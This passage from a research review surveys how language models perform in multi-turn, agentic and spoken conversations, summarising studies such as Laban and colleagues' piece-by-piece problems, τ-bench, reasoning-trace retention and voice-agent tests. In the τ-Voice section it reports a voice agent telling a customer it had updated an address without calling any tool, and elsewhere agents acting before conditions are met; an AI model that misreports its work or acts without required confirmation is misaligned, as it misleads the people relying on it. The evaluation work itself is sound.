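Avoidance and guessing explain most of the loss on the tasks about distance, direction and routes. Refusing to work out a distance doesn't show that a model can't do it, and all eight models could when the question was asked alone.

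### Problems revealed piece by piece

BOULDER gives the model everything it needs before the final question. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied conversations in which the user reveals the problem gradually. They split existing test problems into pieces, as in this example from GSM8K, the set of school maths problems:

1. How long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
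2. He is preparing for a snowball fight with his sister.
3. He can make 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He needs 60 in total.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

After the fourth piece, Jay seems to need three hours. The fifth changes the answer to five, because eight snowballs melt every hour and he gains only 12 an hour. A model that answers as soon as it can will say three, and that answer stays in its context.

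Laban and colleagues presented each problem in three ways: in its original wording, split into pieces that were all listed in one message, and as a conversation in which another language model, GPT-4o mini, played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The list version tests whether any drop in performance comes from the rewording rather than the conversation. They tested 15 models on 600 problems from six tasks, including programming, database queries and summaries, and ran each version ten times, for more than 200,000 conversations.

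Models scored about 95 per cent as well with the list as with the original problem, so the rewording did little harm. In conversation their scores fell by 39 per cent on average. The table shows the results on the school maths problems, with two reasoning models at the bottom.

| Model | Original problem | All pieces at once | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.8% | 91.9% | 67.9% |
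| GPT-4.1 | 91.7% | 89.7% | 70.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85.4% | 87.2% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.2% | 89.3% | 64.3% |
| o3 | 81.6% | 80.0% | 63.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 92.9% | 67.3% |

The reasoning models' scores fell about as much as the others'. Over all six tasks, o3 kept 64 per cent of its original score and DeepSeek-R1 61 per cent, while the other models kept between 51 and 66 per cent. On problems with a right answer, the models even had extra chances in conversation, because they could try after every message and the conversation ended only when an attempt was correct or the messages ran out.

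The loss came mostly from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran each model ten times on each problem and compared its 90th-percentile score with its 10th-percentile score. The 90th-percentile score was only 16 per cent lower in conversation than with the complete problem, but the gap between the two scores more than doubled, to about 50 points. Setting the models' randomness to zero made answers to complete problems much more consistent but barely improved consistency in conversation.

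The researchers trace the failures to four behaviours. Models offer a full solution too early and fill the gaps with assumptions. They hold on to their earlier attempts, pay too little attention to messages in the middle of the conversation, and write replies so long that their own assumptions get mixed up with what the user said. The last behaviour may be worse in reasoning models, whose replies were on average 33 per cent longer. Although these models could reason before every reply, they still answered before they had the missing facts.

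Splitting a problem into only two pieces was enough to cause the effect in both models tested this way. Repeating the user's earlier messages helped. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93.0 with the original problem and 59.1 in conversation. The conversation score rose to 65.3 when each message repeated all the earlier ones, and to 76.6 when a final message restated everything. The final restatement is hard to use in practice because an assistant doesn't know which message will be the last.

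The size of the loss depends on the task. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) used the same design to test ten models, several of them newer, on questions that require combining several facts. Without access to documents, the models' scores fell by 17 per cent when the clues came one at a time. They fell by 11.7 per cent when the system searched a collection of documents at every turn, using everything the user had said so far. Part of the loss came from the search, because a vague clue makes a poor search query. In other cases the search found the right passages and the model still failed to combine them.

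*Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a training method that closed most of the gap between dialogue and single-message performance in tests on five models. The method trains a model on its own answers to fully stated problems. The model learns to hold back while information is missing and, at the last message, to answer as it would have if everything had come at once. The evaluation used only about 100 problems per task, and one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, got worse at fully stated problems after the training.

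### The model's own earlier replies

If a premature answer does harm by staying in the context, removing it should help. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested this by replacing each of the model's earlier replies with a short placeholder and keeping all the user's messages. On the piece-by-piece maths problems, the models recovered part of the loss but not all of it. In some of the recovered cases, the model had invented a detail early on and carried it through several turns. In one, a flawed argument from an earlier turn had led the model to conclude that the problem was impossible.

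The researchers then used real conversations from two public collections of chat logs. Four models, including GPT-5.2, wrote replies with the full history and with various parts of it removed, and another model, GPT-5, judged which replies were better.

| What the model could read | Result compared with the full conversation |
|---|---|
| The user's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | Often as good or better |
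| Only the previous message and reply | Often about as good |
| Only the user's messages | Somewhat lower quality, equally on topic |
| Only the current message | Much worse |

The loss from removing the replies was small, partly because 36.4 per cent of the later user messages in these chats made sense by themselves. But some follow-ups need the earlier reply, as when a user says that the second reference in a list is wrong. A summary keeps some of that information and, according to Huang and colleagues, makes a model less likely to repeat itself. Replies were about 25 per cent shorter with summaries than with the full conversation.

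They also measured how often earlier replies caused new mistakes. In one conversation, a user asked for code that plotted data with one method, UMAP, and later asked for another, t-SNE. The model copied a setting meant for UMAP into the new code, which introduced a bug. A model that classified 729 of GPT-5.2's replies flagged such errors in 104 of them (14.3 per cent), across 39.3 per cent of the conversations. The most common type was keeping the content or style of an earlier reply after the user had asked for something else.

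To test whether long text of any kind would have the same effect, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. All 96 of the errors they retested disappeared. Length is therefore an unlikely cause, but the test is less decisive than that result suggests. Replacing the replies also removed any mistakes the model could have copied, and because the researchers retested only replies that the classifier had flagged, any false alarms would probably have disappeared too.

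Munnangi and Savage (2026) found something different in *ThReadMed-QA*, which had five models answer, in order, questions that patients had asked verified doctors on Reddit. Scores fell between the first question and the third, from 75.2 to 59.0 out of 100 for GPT-5 and from 72.3 to 47.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Replacing the models' earlier replies with the doctors' own raised Claude Haiku's score on the third question slightly, to 50.8, but lowered GPT-5's further, to 50.0, and also lowered the scores of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B.

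They conclude that most of the decline came from harder questions. A paired design would control for difficulty, but forum threads have no stand-alone version to compare with. The doctors' replies may also have been less useful to the models than the models' own, since the doctors' averaged 62 words and GPT-5's averaged 386. The study also found that GPT-5 was wrong 38.6 per cent of the time after a wrong answer and only 6.3 per cent after a right one. Earlier errors may have caused later ones, but the same pattern would appear if some patients had harder problems throughout.

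### Can a separate trace solve the problem?

A reasoning model might avoid the failures in BOULDER by working through the list of trains in a trace that the user never sees, then replying in one friendly sentence. It would no longer have to choose between a conversational reply and written steps. Kartáč and colleagues mention this solution but didn't test it, and they consider it impractical for this kind of assistant because the long traces cost money and keep the user waiting. A later section covers the delay.

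The best available comparison comes from *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a test from the Chinese technology company Tencent. It has 209 scripted conversations in Chinese, between 12 and 76 turns long, modelled on real failures of a chatbot. The researchers ran five models with and without thinking. The table gives the average share of the requirements that the five models met, weighted by importance.

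| What the last message requires | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Picking out the objects that meet a complicated condition | 58.2% | 78.7% |
| Using a detail the user mentioned once in passing | 31.0% | 49.1% |
| Following dozens of rules about format, length and numbers | 64.4% | 77.5% |
| Working out what "it" refers to, many turns back | 38.9% | 46.2% |
| Using the latest values after many revisions | 60.4% | 63.5% |
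| Holding back until a formal condition is met | 54.3% | 55.2% |

Thinking raised every model's overall score by 7 to 14 points. For the tasks on objects and on "it", the researchers gave all the models the same earlier replies, so thinking must have improved the final reply. In the other four tasks, each model read its own earlier replies, so part of the gain may come from better earlier replies.

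Ye and colleagues found that letting models think first made almost no difference to whether they held back when the conditions for acting had not been met, and models that could think still often acted too early. In one conversation, the user sets out the formal conditions for putting a batch of medicine into quarantine. Later messages raise only informal concerns, for example through a screenshot and an unsigned draft, and then a manager asks for a list of quarantine actions. The model should report that no condition has been met and not draw up the list.

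This may explain why the two kinds of evidence about traces seem to conflict. In BOULDER, the final question comes with all the data, and the models fail mainly because they answer without working through it, so a trace should help. In Laban and colleagues' conversations, the data are incomplete and the model should wait or ask. Thinking longer doesn't supply the missing facts, and neither o3 nor DeepSeek-R1 held up better than the other models. Both date from early 2025, and newer reasoning models may be better at waiting, but the small gain in the quarantine task suggests that the weakness remains.

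A model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning in a separate trace might also lose sight of instructions about how to reply. The *Hy-MultiTurn* task with dozens of rules gives some evidence against this. In one conversation, the user wants an official notice about food safety whose title has exactly 21 or 23 characters, whose main text has 500 to 600, and which uses one common character no more than seven times. A program checks the result. All five models followed such rules better with thinking, by 3 to 22 points.

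But many of these rules involve counting, which written steps make easier. The result is weaker evidence about instructions that need no calculation, such as keeping a friendly tone or replying in two sentences. BOULDER tested limits of that kind, but not with reasoning models. A travel assistant would need a long private trace followed by a short polite reply, and that combination has not been tested against the same question asked alone.

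### Scripted conversations and real ones

A script makes a fair comparison possible, but it also removes much of what happens in a conversation. In BOULDER the model writes only one reply, so early mistakes can't cause trouble later, which was the main problem in Laban and colleagues' experiment. The model also can't recover from a mistake. When DeepSeek V3.2 asked for a hotel name it already had, the test counted a failure, but a real user would probably have repeated the name and received an answer. The next section covers tests in which a simulated user replies.

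BOULDER's four travel subjects are a narrow sample too, and the models got no worked examples or extra training. The lack of tools matters most in practice, because a company building a travel assistant would probably give it a route planner and a price calculator. The model would then only have to call them with the right inputs. The large losses on distances and prices occurred when the models had to do this work themselves.

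Laban and colleagues believe that their simulation underestimates the problem, because their simulated user always supplies every fact in the end and stays on topic. But the user reveals at most one fact per message, which few people would do on purpose, and the experiment leaves out the self-contained messages that make up over a third of the follow-ups in Huang and colleagues' chat logs. The 39 per cent loss therefore measures how models cope when every message adds to one unfinished problem, not how much worse they are in an average chat.

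## Simulated customer service, and what systems keep of their reasoning between turns

In BOULDER the conversation ends with the model's reply. Other tests continue it, with a second language model playing a customer who answers questions, agrees to things and changes direction. The model under test can also call tools that change a database, and researchers call such a model an agent.

### A customer, a policy and a database

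*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of this kind. It has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. In each setting the agent gets a written policy and about a dozen tools for looking up and changing records. GPT-4 plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see.

In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for their cheapest versions. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she has to choose, she wants the option that saves her more money, but she also wants to know how much each would save. The agent has to look up the order and the cheaper products, work out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, and then process only the return.

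A program grades the result by comparing the final database with the one the right actions would have produced, and by checking that the agent's messages contain the two amounts. The conversation can take any course, and no human has to judge it. Some bad service still passes, however. An agent that processed the return without asking Davis to confirm it would break the policy but get full marks.

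### Succeeding every time

A shop needs its agent to handle the same request properly every time, and an average score can hide inconsistency. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k of the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts.

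Suppose two agents each try two tasks four times.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Agent B | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 17% | 0% |

Four attempts form six possible pairs, and only one pair consists of agent B's two successes, so its pass^2 is one in six. Both agents succeed half the time, but a company could give agent A the first task and keep the second for its staff, while agent B isn't dependable at either.

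GPT-4o, the best model in 2024, solved 61.2 per cent of the shop tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 was just under 25 per cent. If every task had been equally hard for it, the chance of eight successes in a row would have been about 2 per cent (0.612⁸). So GPT-4o was more like agent A than you would guess from its average. It solved some tasks nearly every time and failed mostly on the others.

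### The first results

GPT-4o solved 35.2 per cent of the airline tasks, which have more complicated rules. Claude 3 Opus scored 44.2 per cent on the shop tasks and 34.7 per cent on the airline tasks, and GPT-3.5 scored 20.0 and 10.8 per cent. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the models failed for reasons that connect these results to the earlier experiments.

Yao and colleagues read 36 failed shop conversations in which the agent was at fault. In 55 per cent of them, the agent chose the right kind of action but filled in a wrong detail, or it told the customer something wrong, such as an incorrect total price. The tools included a calculator, so these errors resemble the ones that remained when models wrote programs and the machine computed correctly from the wrong inputs. In another 25 per cent, the agent made a wrong decision under the policy. In one case it exchanged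 one item straight away, which used up the order's only exchange, so the customer could not exchange a second item. In the remaining 19 per cent, it dealt with only part of a request.

When the researchers removed the policy from the agent's instructions, GPT-4o's score fell by 4.4 points on the shop tasks and 22.4 on the airline tasks. Most of its success on the shop tasks therefore came from common sense, and the airline tasks are the better test of whether an agent can reason from written rules.

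### When the customer has to act

In τ-bench, only the agent can change anything. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telephone company whose customers have faults on their own phones. The agent can change the customer's account, but only the customer can switch off airplane mode or restart the phone, so the agent has to ask. The simulated customer has 30 tools for reading and changing a simulated phone. Some simulated customers play a patient office administrator, and others play a retired librarian who gets flustered by technical terms.

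GPT-4.1 solved 74 per cent of the shop tasks, 56 per cent of the airline tasks and 34 per cent of the telephone tasks. To find out how much of the difficulty came from dealing with a customer, Barres and colleagues ran the telephone tasks again without one. The agent got a written summary of the problem and controlled every tool, including those on the phone. The success rate was 18 percentage points higher for GPT-4.1 and 25 points higher for o4-mini, a reasoning model.

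This is close to the paired design of the previous section, since both versions have the same faults and repairs. The comparison is slightly less clean, though, because the written summary also gave the agent the criteria for success, which a customer might not mention. Part of the gap may come from that, and part from mistakes by the simulated customer.

Long tasks were also hard without a conversation. With a customer, success was close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. Removing the customer raised success by 30 to 40 points on short tasks, but by less than 20 on long ones. In a third version, the agent had a customer and a complete list of the right actions. The list helped both models, and o4-mini more than GPT-4.1.

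### Where newer models stand

Scores have risen since then. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026), a report on the Audex family of audio and text models, lists τ²-bench results for several models of modest size, including 78.0 per cent for Qwen3.5-Omni Flash, 57.2 for the 30-billion-parameter Audex and 41.7 for a 2-billion-parameter version. GPT-4.1's three results from 2025 average about 55 per cent, so if the newer figures are averages of the same kind, a 30-billion-parameter model now does about as well as a leading commercial model did then. The strongest models of late 2026 are well ahead of these small ones in general, and probably on τ²-bench too.

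Very high scores on the older tasks would be hard to interpret, because the simulated customer also makes mistakes. Barres and colleagues had people read 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played the customer. In 13 per cent of the airline conversations and 12 per cent of the shop conversations, the customer made an error that left the task impossible, for example by asking for something that contradicted its instructions. At that rate a perfect agent would score about 87 per cent. The rate was 6 per cent in the telephone tasks, because the phone's tools limit what the customer can do.

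### A tool that only records a thought

An agent in these tests has to work through new information in the middle of a conversation, after a tool has returned a customer's record. In 2025 Anthropic published results for a "think" tool intended for this situation. The model calls it with some text, as it would call any other tool, but the tool doesn't look anything up or change the database. The text stays in the context, so the tool is in effect a scratchpad that the model can use between other actions.

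Anthropic tested the tool on τ-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the airline tasks, pass^1 was 0.370 without the tool and 0.570 with the tool and an optimized prompt that gave examples of how to reason about customer requests. These airline figures come from the article's text, and copies of its results table show slightly different ones. On the retail tasks, the tool raised pass^1 from 0.783 to 0.812 with no special prompt. The advantage held for pass^k up to five attempts.

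Anthropic also tested extended thinking, its name for the separate trace that Claude writes before it replies. On the airline tasks, extended thinking did about as well as the think tool without the special prompt. Both did better than Claude with neither, but much worse than the tool with the prompt. On the retail tasks, the think tool did best.

The 20-point gain on the airline tasks is hard to credit to the tool alone, because none of the four set-ups Anthropic compared used the optimized prompt by itself or with extended thinking. Much of the gain may have come from the examples in the prompt, which showed the model how to apply that airline's rules. The article doesn't make clear whether Anthropic refined the prompt on the same tasks it reported results for. Doing so would inflate the score.

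Yao and colleagues tried a think function in 2024 and found no improvement. They suggested that models of the time had not been trained to reason that way. The later success with Claude 3.7 Sonnet fits that explanation, although the prompt could also account for the success.

A test outside customer service gives cleaner evidence that such a tool can help. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes a system that solves visual puzzles by giving several copies of a model different roles. It solved 57.50 per cent of the puzzles with a think tool and 51.75 per cent without, a difference too large to be chance, but removing the tool cut the cost by 32 per cent. Most of the system's lead over a single call to the model came from its other parts.

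Anthropic has since added a note to its article recommending extended thinking over a separate think tool in most cases. In 2025 extended thinking mainly took place before the model began to respond, whereas the think tool let the model stop and reason about each new result. Newer Claude models can reason between tool calls without the think tool, which removes much of the need for it.

### What happens to a trace

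A model can use its earlier reasoning only if the software puts that reasoning back into the context. Whether the software does so depends on the stage of the conversation.

Suppose a shop allows one return or exchange per order, as in τ-bench. In the first turn, a customer asks whether she can return a water bottle, and the agent makes one tool call before it replies. In the second turn, she agrees to the return and asks to exchange a chair from the same order. The table lists the text from the first turn and whether the model can still read it.

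| Text from the first turn | Until the first reply | Second turn, traces dropped | Second turn, traces kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's question about the bottle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First trace: the order's status is unknown, so look it up | Yes | No | Yes |
| The tool call asking for the order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The tool's result: delivered, with a bottle at $54.04 and a chair | Yes | Yes | Yes |
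| Second trace: she can return the bottle, but then she can't exchange the chair | Yes | No | Yes |
| The reply: the bottle can go back for $54.04 | – | Yes | Yes |

The tool's result reaches the model in a new request, but it belongs to the same turn because the agent hasn't yet replied to the customer. If the software dropped the first trace at that point, the model would receive the order without the reasoning that led it to look the order up. Dropping traces when the customer speaks again is less drastic, because the policy and the order are still in the context and the model can work out the conflict between the return and the exchange a second time. But it has to notice the conflict again, because the visible reply never mentioned it.

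OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025) explains that the API discards reasoning after each turn, and that o3 and o4-mini were trained to give their best output without it. When a turn includes a tool call, however, developers have to send the reasoning back along with the tool's result. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) gives the same rule for its open models, saying that developers should keep the reasoning while the last message was a tool call and drop it once the model has given a final answer.

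### The rules in late 2026

Since then the companies have moved towards keeping more of the reasoning. The table gives the default for traces from earlier turns. The entries for OpenAI and Anthropic come from their current guides (Anthropic's is called *Thinking*), and those for Google and DeepSeek come from a comparison by Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*.

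| Models | Traces from earlier turns |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, models before GPT-5.6 | Dropped |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 models | Kept |
| Anthropic, Opus from 4.5, Sonnet from 4.6, Haiku 5.5, all Fable and Mythos models | Kept |
| Anthropic, older Opus and Sonnet models, Haiku up to 4.5 | Dropped |
| Google, Gemini models | The application can send them back in encrypted form, but the software doesn't check for them |
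| DeepSeek | Ignored if sent back |

These companies' rules differ in the details. OpenAI lets developers choose either behaviour for GPT-5.6 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, and Anthropic lets them override its default. Google warns that results can get worse when the encrypted traces are missing. DeepSeek advises discarding reasoning traces, but its v4 Flash model keeps them where tool calls are involved, according to *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026).

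Reasoning traces kept between turns take up space in the context, and developers pay for them again as input at every later turn. But an unchanged history is cheaper to process, because the system can reuse work it has already done.

Even a model that normally keeps its traces can lose them. OpenAI and Anthropic encrypt the full reasoning, and only certain models can read it. If an application switches from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.1 Sol, or from Claude Fable 5.2 to Claude Opus 5.5, halfway through a conversation, the earlier reasoning is lost. OpenAI describes this as partly a safeguard against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's output. Editing earlier text can have the same effect. GPT-6.2 drops any trace that follows the edit, and Anthropic explains that with some Claude models the request fails unless the developer agrees to drop the affected traces.

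### What the companies report

In OpenAI's tests, sending the reasoning back to the model during tool use improved results on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, by about 3 per cent. *Why we built the Responses API* (Coffey and Mital, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 5 per cent better on τ-bench through OpenAI's newer interface, which preserves reasoning between calls, than through the older one, which does not.

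The 5 per cent gain must have come mainly from keeping the trace between tool calls within a turn. GPT-5 came out before GPT-5.6, so by default it couldn't read traces from earlier turns through either interface.

MiniMax, a Chinese company, reports a similar experiment in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). Removing earlier reasoning before each call to its M2 model lowered scores on several agent tests, especially in long web searches and software engineering. MiniMax counts each action and its result as a turn, so the experiment removed reasoning within a single task, which OpenAI had always told developers to keep. MiniMax had a practical reason to raise the subject, having complained in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that many applications never sent M2's reasoning back to it, so the model did worse than it should have.

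Companies are well placed to run these tests because they can change what a commercial model reads without changing anything else. OpenAI and MiniMax both found a gain from keeping reasoning during tool use, which makes the direction of the effect believable. The size is less certain, because OpenAI gives a single percentage for each test, with no number of runs or margin of error, and a company can choose which results to publish. Coffey and Mital were also trying to persuade developers to adopt a product. A gain measured on GPT-5 is weak evidence about a model trained under a different rule.

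### Tests by outside researchers

Li and colleagues' own experiment shows how much that last point matters. They tested eight open models on conversations of two to eight turns from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a collection of tasks that require correct tool calls. In one condition, the model could read all its earlier traces. In another, the software removed the traces from every earlier turn but kept those of the current one, along with all the tool calls, results and visible replies. The researchers ran everything three times, and the official checker graded the outcomes without any information about the condition. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved.

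| Model | Traces kept | Earlier turns' traces dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8% | 0.5% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2% | 2.7% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3% | 15.3% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9% | 4.9% |

Two models did far worse without their earlier traces, and most of the others hardly changed. Size doesn't explain the pattern, because three models with 32 billion parameters got different results. Training is a more likely cause. The standard prompt format for Qwen3 removes earlier traces by default, so those models may have learned to do without them, but Li and colleagues didn't test this. R1-Distill-14B did better without its traces, though it failed nearly every task either way.

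The success rates also don't reflect all of the damage. In one task, Qwen3-8B made six tool calls with its traces and 410 without them, and succeeded both times. In another, Baichuan-M2-32B finished correctly after four calls with its traces, but stopped after one call without them.

*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports a different result for Qwen3-8B. Using the same collection of tasks, it found that keeping earlier reasoning improved Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B by about 3 to 5 per cent, whereas Li and colleagues' margin of error for Qwen3-8B runs from a 2.2-point gain to a 3.2-point loss. The two studies may have dropped different parts of the reasoning. If *On Effectiveness and Efficiency* also removed traces between tool calls, its result would match what the companies found.

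Mouseli and Moayedi compared the effects of old and new reasoning in a file system task. Qwen3-8B rarely broke the rule on locked files as long as it reasoned before each command, even when the software deleted that reasoning afterwards. Keeping the old reasoning lowered the violation rate by only another 0.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. But in episodes twice as long, keeping it cut the rate from 4.6 to 1.7 per cent.

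Keeping the earlier traces also helped when the model had to act without fresh reasoning. In 400 saved decisions, it reduced violations from 21 to 5. Part of the drop came from the model trying to move fewer files, which gave it fewer chances to break the rule.

All these tasks have a definite right answer. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* tested Qwen3.8-Flash in conversations where success is a matter of degree: social role-play, emotional support, bargaining, and persuading someone to give money. Keeping earlier reasoning raised the average margin in bargaining from 0.51 to 0.57 but lowered the average result in the other three. The model reused fewer of its earlier phrases when it could read its old reasoning than when it could not, which suggests that it was not simply repeating its old thoughts.

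## Spoken conversation under time pressure

Methods that write out reasoning before answering are hardest to use in spoken conversation, because people usually expect a reply within a second or two and a long trace takes far longer to write. In *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud*, Ao, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran their main delay tests at 40 tokens a second. At that speed, a 1,000-token trace means 25 seconds of silence. At 160 tokens a second, the fastest speed they tried, the silence still lasts more than six seconds. Reading the trace aloud would take over four minutes at 170 words a minute, since 1,000 tokens come to about 750 words.

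A model with a private trace can also write a wrong total and correct it before the user sees anything, whereas a system that starts talking at once can only correct a mistake out loud, after the user has heard it.

Voice systems come in two main designs. A cascade uses one program to turn speech into text, a language model to write a reply, and another program to read the reply aloud. A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio itself, which is usually faster. Some of these models are full-duplex, meaning they can listen and speak at the same time.

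### The same problems in text and in speech

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, built a test called VERA from five existing text tests: competition maths, graduate-level science, hard web searches, factual questions and finding things in long documents. They rewrote the questions to sound natural when spoken and recorded them with a speech program, giving 2,931 spoken items. They tested 12 voice systems and several text models. The table shows five of these, with the average over the five kinds of question.

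| System | Competition maths | Factual questions | Average | Time to first response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in text, low effort | 74.8% | 48.3% | 51.7% | 4.5 s |
| GPT-4o in text | 10.4% | 37.5% | 16.5% | 1.0 s |
| GPT-5 reasons, a second model speaks | 59.1% | 31.0% | 27.0% | 10.5 s |
| GPT-realtime | 6.1% | 27.4% | 11.3% | 2.7 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, audio version | 3.5% | 17.0% | 10.3% | 0.9 s |

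GPT-realtime, OpenAI's voice model, scored nearly 69 points below GPT-5 on maths, but only about 21 points below it on factual questions, which need little working out. Among the voice systems that replied within 1.5 seconds, Gemini did best, averaging about 10 per cent, while the other five averaged less than 2 per cent.

The third row of the table shows a cascade that separates reasoning from speaking. GPT-5 works on the problem while Llama 3.3 70B, a faster model, turns GPT-5's reasoning into a short spoken reply. The cascade recovered most of the loss on maths, but it scored only 0.2 per cent on the long documents, against 80.8 for GPT-5 in text, because those questions require exact wording and the speaking model rephrased what it received. It also contradicted itself and added unsupported facts more often than the other systems did. Transcribing the question took 9.7 of the 10.5 seconds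 before it began to speak, so a system that transcribed while the user was still talking would have replied much sooner.

Lin and colleagues warn that their results describe the systems on the market and don't prove that speech causes the loss. GPT-5 and GPT-realtime are different models with different training, and neither was tested in both text and speech. Also, only GPT-5 could search the web during the test.

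GPT-4o's result suggests another explanation for much of the gap. GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, and it solved only 10.4 per cent of the maths problems in text, close to GPT-realtime's score. The gap on maths may therefore come mostly from whether a model writes a long reasoning trace, and speech may matter because it leaves no time for one.

Lin and colleagues think the cause is more fundamental than a shortage of time. Their evidence comes from Audio Flamingo 3, an open voice model with an optional thinking mode. Thinking raised its delay from 2.4 to 15.1 seconds, while its average score fell from 1.7 to 1.5 per cent. But the model got none of the maths problems right in either mode, so it was too weak to show what a better model could do with more time. Other voice models, described below, gained 14 to 22 points on easier maths when they reasoned before speaking.

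### Customer service by telephone

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turns the simulated customer service of τ²-bench into telephone calls. The 278 tasks come from the same shop, airline and telephone company, and a speech program gives the simulated caller one of seven voices. In the clean condition, the caller has an American accent and there is no background noise or interruption. In the realistic condition, callers have various accents, dogs bark, parts of the audio drop out, and the caller sometimes interrupts, coughs or says "hold on" to someone else in the room.

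| System | Clean audio | Realistic audio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in text | 85% | – |
| GPT-4.1 in text | 54% | – |
| xAI's voice agent | 51% | 38% |
| OpenAI's gpt-realtime-1.5 | 49% | 35% |
| Google's Gemini Live 2.5 | 31% | 26% |

The two text models had no audio, so they have one score each. As in VERA, the best voice systems scored close to a text model that doesn't reason at length, and far below one that does. These scores are averages, though, and on the telephone-company tasks xAI's agent solved 58 per cent in clean audio, well above GPT-4.1's 34 per cent in text.

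Accents did the most harm on average. In the shop tasks, adding only varied accents cut xAI's success rate from 48 to 30 per cent and hardly affected Google's. The accents came from a speech program, so real callers might give different results. Adding only noise lowered the three systems' success rates by four points on average.

Ray and colleagues reviewed 43 calls that voice agents had failed in clean audio, all on tasks that two text models had both solved. The agent was at fault in 34 of them. It made reasoning mistakes in 13, misheard something in 10, made something up in 6, and stopped responding or ran out of time in the rest. One agent said it had updated a customer's address when it had not called any tool. Mishearing was especially harmful at the start of a call, when agents often got a name or email address wrong even though the caller had spelled it out. They then couldn't identify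 the customer and could do nothing else.

The caller in these tests is more patient than a real one, and tools return results instantly. A real agent waiting for a slow booking system would have more silence to fill.

### Newer voice systems on everyday tasks

In *DUPLEXWORLD*, Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial speech-to-speech systems on banking, insurance, travel, healthcare, deliveries and city navigation. They ran 144 scenarios several times each, for a total of 3,825 conversations. The table gives averages over the six settings with realistic sound. The last column scores how well a system times its turns to speak, where 1 is perfect.

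| System | Tasks completed | Timing of turns |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | 49.0% | – |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 43.3% | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 39.8% | 0.39 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1-mini | 18.8% | 0.52 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Sonic | 1.1% | 0.57 |

Nova 2 Sonic handled turn-taking reasonably well and was the best at ignoring background speech, yet it completed almost no tasks. Gemini had the worst timing because it paused to call tools, but the tool calls helped it complete tasks. A smooth conversation is therefore poor evidence that the system has solved the problem.

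The two leaders were also unreliable. Both were about half as likely to complete the same task three times out of three as to complete it once. All the systems misheard details such as account numbers over the simulated telephone line, getting about one in six wrong on average.

Guiding a walker through a grid of streets is a state-tracking task, and a harder one than the boxes and cups. The assistant has the whole map and the walker's rough location, but no tool that gives the walker's heading. The route comes as compass directions, so the assistant has to track the heading itself and translate "north" into, for example, "turn around". The walker may also keep moving while the assistant works this out, so an instruction can be wrong by the time the walker hears it.

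Gemini brought the walker to the right place in 98 per cent of these conversations, but only 49 per cent counted as successes, because the route also had to be reasonably direct. GPT-Realtime-2.1 reached the destination in 40 per cent. Nearly all the failures came from running out of time, and only six ended at a wrong address. The assistants that most often had the walker try streets and read signs were the least likely to get the walker to the destination, which suggests that many of them had lost track of the walker's location or direction.

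Bhosale and colleagues did not run a text model on the same scenarios, so their test can't measure the gap between text and speech. Their clock is also simulated, and a slow model's delay doesn't shift events in the conversation, so the success rates don't measure how long a real caller would wait.

### Using the time that conversation already contains

Researchers have tried to fit the reasoning into time when somebody is already talking. The system in *LTS-VoiceAgent* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reasons while the user speaks, and the one in *Mind-Paced Speaking* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reasons while it speaks. Ao and colleagues kept the long reasoning trace but filled the silence with spoken progress reports. All three groups used Spoken-MQA, a set of spoken maths questions that range from plain sums to multi-step word problems.

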